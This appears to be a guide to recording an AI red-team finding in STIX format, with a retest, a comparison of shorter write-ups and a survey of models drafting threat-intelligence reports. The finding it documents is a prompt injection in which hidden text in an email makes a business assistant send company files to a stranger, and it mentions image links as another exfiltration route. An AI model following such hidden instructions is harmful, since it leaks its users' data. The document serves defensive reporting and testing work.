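| The key under `extensions` | Four objects to the extension definition | Where to look up the added fields |

The `mitigates` link has a lower confidence value because the team didn't test the advice. The assistant might have another way to send data out, such as an image link in its answer.

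The marking whose ID begins with `f88d31f6` is AMBER, `34098fce` is GREEN, and `613f2e26` is WHITE, the older name for CLEAR. A label covers only the object that cites it, so marking only the report AMBER would leave the vulnerability object unlabelled.

Several details of the record come from OASIS's rules for STIX:

- Times are in UTC, with at least three decimal places in `created` and `modified`.
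- The score is in a field called `cvss_vector`, which avoids the reserved name `severity`.
- STIX forbids empty lists. A tester who can't see the assistant's tools should enter `["unknown"]` or leave the field out.
- Every extension definition must name its creator, although a reporter can stay anonymous by omitting `created_by_ref` elsewhere. A standards group should therefore publish the definition, so that each reporter doesn't have to.

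This check was done by hand. A team that adapts the record should also run it through a STIX parser and test it in a recipient's software.

### Adding a retest

On 11 December, the developer adds a setting that makes employees approve every message. The red team repeats the test the next day with the setting on and updates the vulnerability object:

| Property | 1 December | 12 December |
| --- | --- | --- |
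| `id` and `created` | As in the record | Unchanged |
| `modified` | 1 December, 09:00 | 12 December, 16:30 |
| `test_runs` | run-1: no approval, 18 successes in 60 | run-1 unchanged; run-2: approval required, 17 sends tried, 0 successes in 60 |

The team adds run-2 to the list and leaves run-1 in place. OASIS doesn't specify what recipients should do with earlier versions, so if the team replaced the old numbers, a recipient whose software keeps only the latest version would lose them. Each run also records its own configuration, because a single shared copy would make it look as if both tests required approval.

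The new version needs a new `modified` time so that the recipient's software can identify the first version as older and ignore it if it arrives late. If two different versions have the same identifier and `modified` time, STIX doesn't define which one to use.

The new advice, "Make employees approve every message", needs its own course-of-action object because it isn't a correction of the old advice. A second `mitigates` link cites run-2 as its basis, and a new version of the report adds the course of action and the link to its list of objects.

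A script declined every approval request in the test, so the zero in run-2 shows that the approval step appeared each time the assistant tried to send a file. It doesn't show that a busy employee would decline. MITRE acknowledges that approvals create extra work and suggests requiring more of them for actions with serious consequences. The 17 attempted sends show that the model still follows the hidden instruction about as often as before.

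If the developer runs its own test, it should publish the result in a note linked to the vulnerability. If it publishes a revised copy of the object instead, it should connect the two with `derived-from`. OASIS defines the original as the source of that link and the new object as the target, although the name suggests the reverse.

### What shorter versions lose

The same finding might look like this as a CVE-style entry:

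> Assistant A, web version. A remote attacker can obtain company files through an instruction hidden in an email. CWE-1427. CVSS 4.0: 7.1.

In plain text, the red team might write:

> Hidden text in an email can make Assistant A send files to a stranger. The attack worked in 18 of 60 tests. We recommend requiring employees to approve every message.

| Fact | CVE-style entry | Plain text |
| --- | --- | --- |
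| Product and kind of harm | Yes | Yes |
| Standard name for the weakness | Yes | No |
| Success rate | No | Yes, but not in a field |
| Setting that makes the attack possible | No | Only implied |
| Result of the retest | No | No |
| Model still follows the instruction | No | No |
| Basis for each claim | No | No |

Either write-up could include more detail, but the CVE-style entry would still have trouble describing the fix. Two companies may use the same web version of Assistant A, one with approval switched on and the other without it, and a list of affected versions can't distinguish between them.

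Plain text is still the best choice for a manager who needs to decide today whether to turn on the setting. But when the facts change, someone has to find and correct every copy. A red team can write the structured record first and generate the short versions from it, but not the other way round.

### Can a language model write the record?

The JSON above is tedious to write by hand, so teams will want to automate it. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) surveyed 18 people who produce threat intelligence at five organisations. Only three used language models to analyse logs when producing it, but 14 thought AI would be useful for finding and removing private information, and 11 for translating between formats.

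Vasan and colleagues then tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on both tasks. They started from five published reports of real break-ins, using one to adjust their prompts and four for the final test. They ran each model three times on each input and counted an answer only if it appeared in at least two runs.

For the redaction test, they inserted a made-up victim's details into the reports. The four test reports contained 92 identifying values, such as names and internal addresses, and ten phrases that hinted at the victim's industry, size or region. One prompt put the victim's privacy first, and the other put the report's usefulness first:

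| Model | Priority | Identifying values removed, of 92 | Other values wrongly removed | Phrases removed, of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Privacy | 92 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Privacy | 91 | 50 | 10 |
| GLM 5.2 | Privacy | 89 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Usefulness | 84 | 12 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Usefulness | 82 | 21 | 3 |
| GLM 5.2 | Usefulness | 89 | 12 | 1 |

The main difficulty was telling the victim's details from the attacker's. Their computers can have similar names, but a report should usually hide the name of the victim's computer and keep the name of the attacker's. Sometimes a detail belongs in both groups, such as an internal address that identifies part of the victim's network but may also show the attacker's route through it. Vasan and colleagues therefore want organisations to write down which details a report must keep and which it may leave out.

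For the email finding, such a policy needs an extra rule to keep a model from misclassifying the red team's test address as an attacker's and listing it as an indicator.

A team that uses a hosted model to redact a report has to send the provider the unredacted version, so the team may prefer to run a model on its own computers. GLM 5.2 redacted reports well enough to make this look practical.

### Valid files with false links

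In the second test, each model received an analyst's finished findings on the four break-ins and had to write them as STIX 2.1. Every file parsed and contained all the techniques and indicators supplied. The models also correctly classified 19 of 21 programs as malware or as ordinary tools that the intruder had misused.

They did much worse at linking the objects. The findings supported 38 links:

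| Model | Correct links | Missed | Unsupported | Unsupported share of its links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34 | 4 | 14 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38 | 0 | 29 | 43% |
| GLM 5.2 | 38 | 0 | 35 | 48% |

For example, a report might link a file's hash to the right program and also to wrong ones. A security team that found the file would then search for programs that were never there.

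The sample is small, the cases are ordinary break-ins rather than AI red-team findings, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. But the test was easier than much real work because an analyst had already established the facts. When the same models had to identify attack techniques from raw malware logs, Claude Opus 4.8 named 227 correctly and 161 incorrectly. A red team that asks a model to choose ATLAS labels from its transcripts should expect similar mistakes.

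A parser can't catch these errors because it checks the form of a file, not whether its claims are true. In the email record, the file would still be valid if `mitigates` were changed to `remediates`, since STIX allows both words there. But a company that read it might close the case, thinking that turning off outgoing messages had removed the flaw.

### Checks before sending

Vasan and colleagues suggest requiring every link to name the finding behind it, though they didn't test this. The example record does so in its `basis` field. A team that uses a model to write its reports should make three checks on every link:

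- **Source.** The link cites a test run, a log entry or another document. Software can reject a link with no source, or one that cites a run missing from the file. An untested claim can stay if the field says so.
- **Human reviewer.** A named person opens the source and checks that it supports the link, including its type and direction. Software can't do this reliably, because a model may cite a real log that shows something else.
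- **Confidence.** The reviewer sets the value after reading the source. If the model filled it in, recipients could mistake a guess for a person's judgement.

The models in the test wrote between 12 and 18 links per file on average, so checking all of them is realistic. The reviewer should also look for each original finding in the file, because checking only the existing links won't reveal the ones the model left out. Claude Opus 4.8 had the fewest unsupported links, but it was also the only model that missed any.
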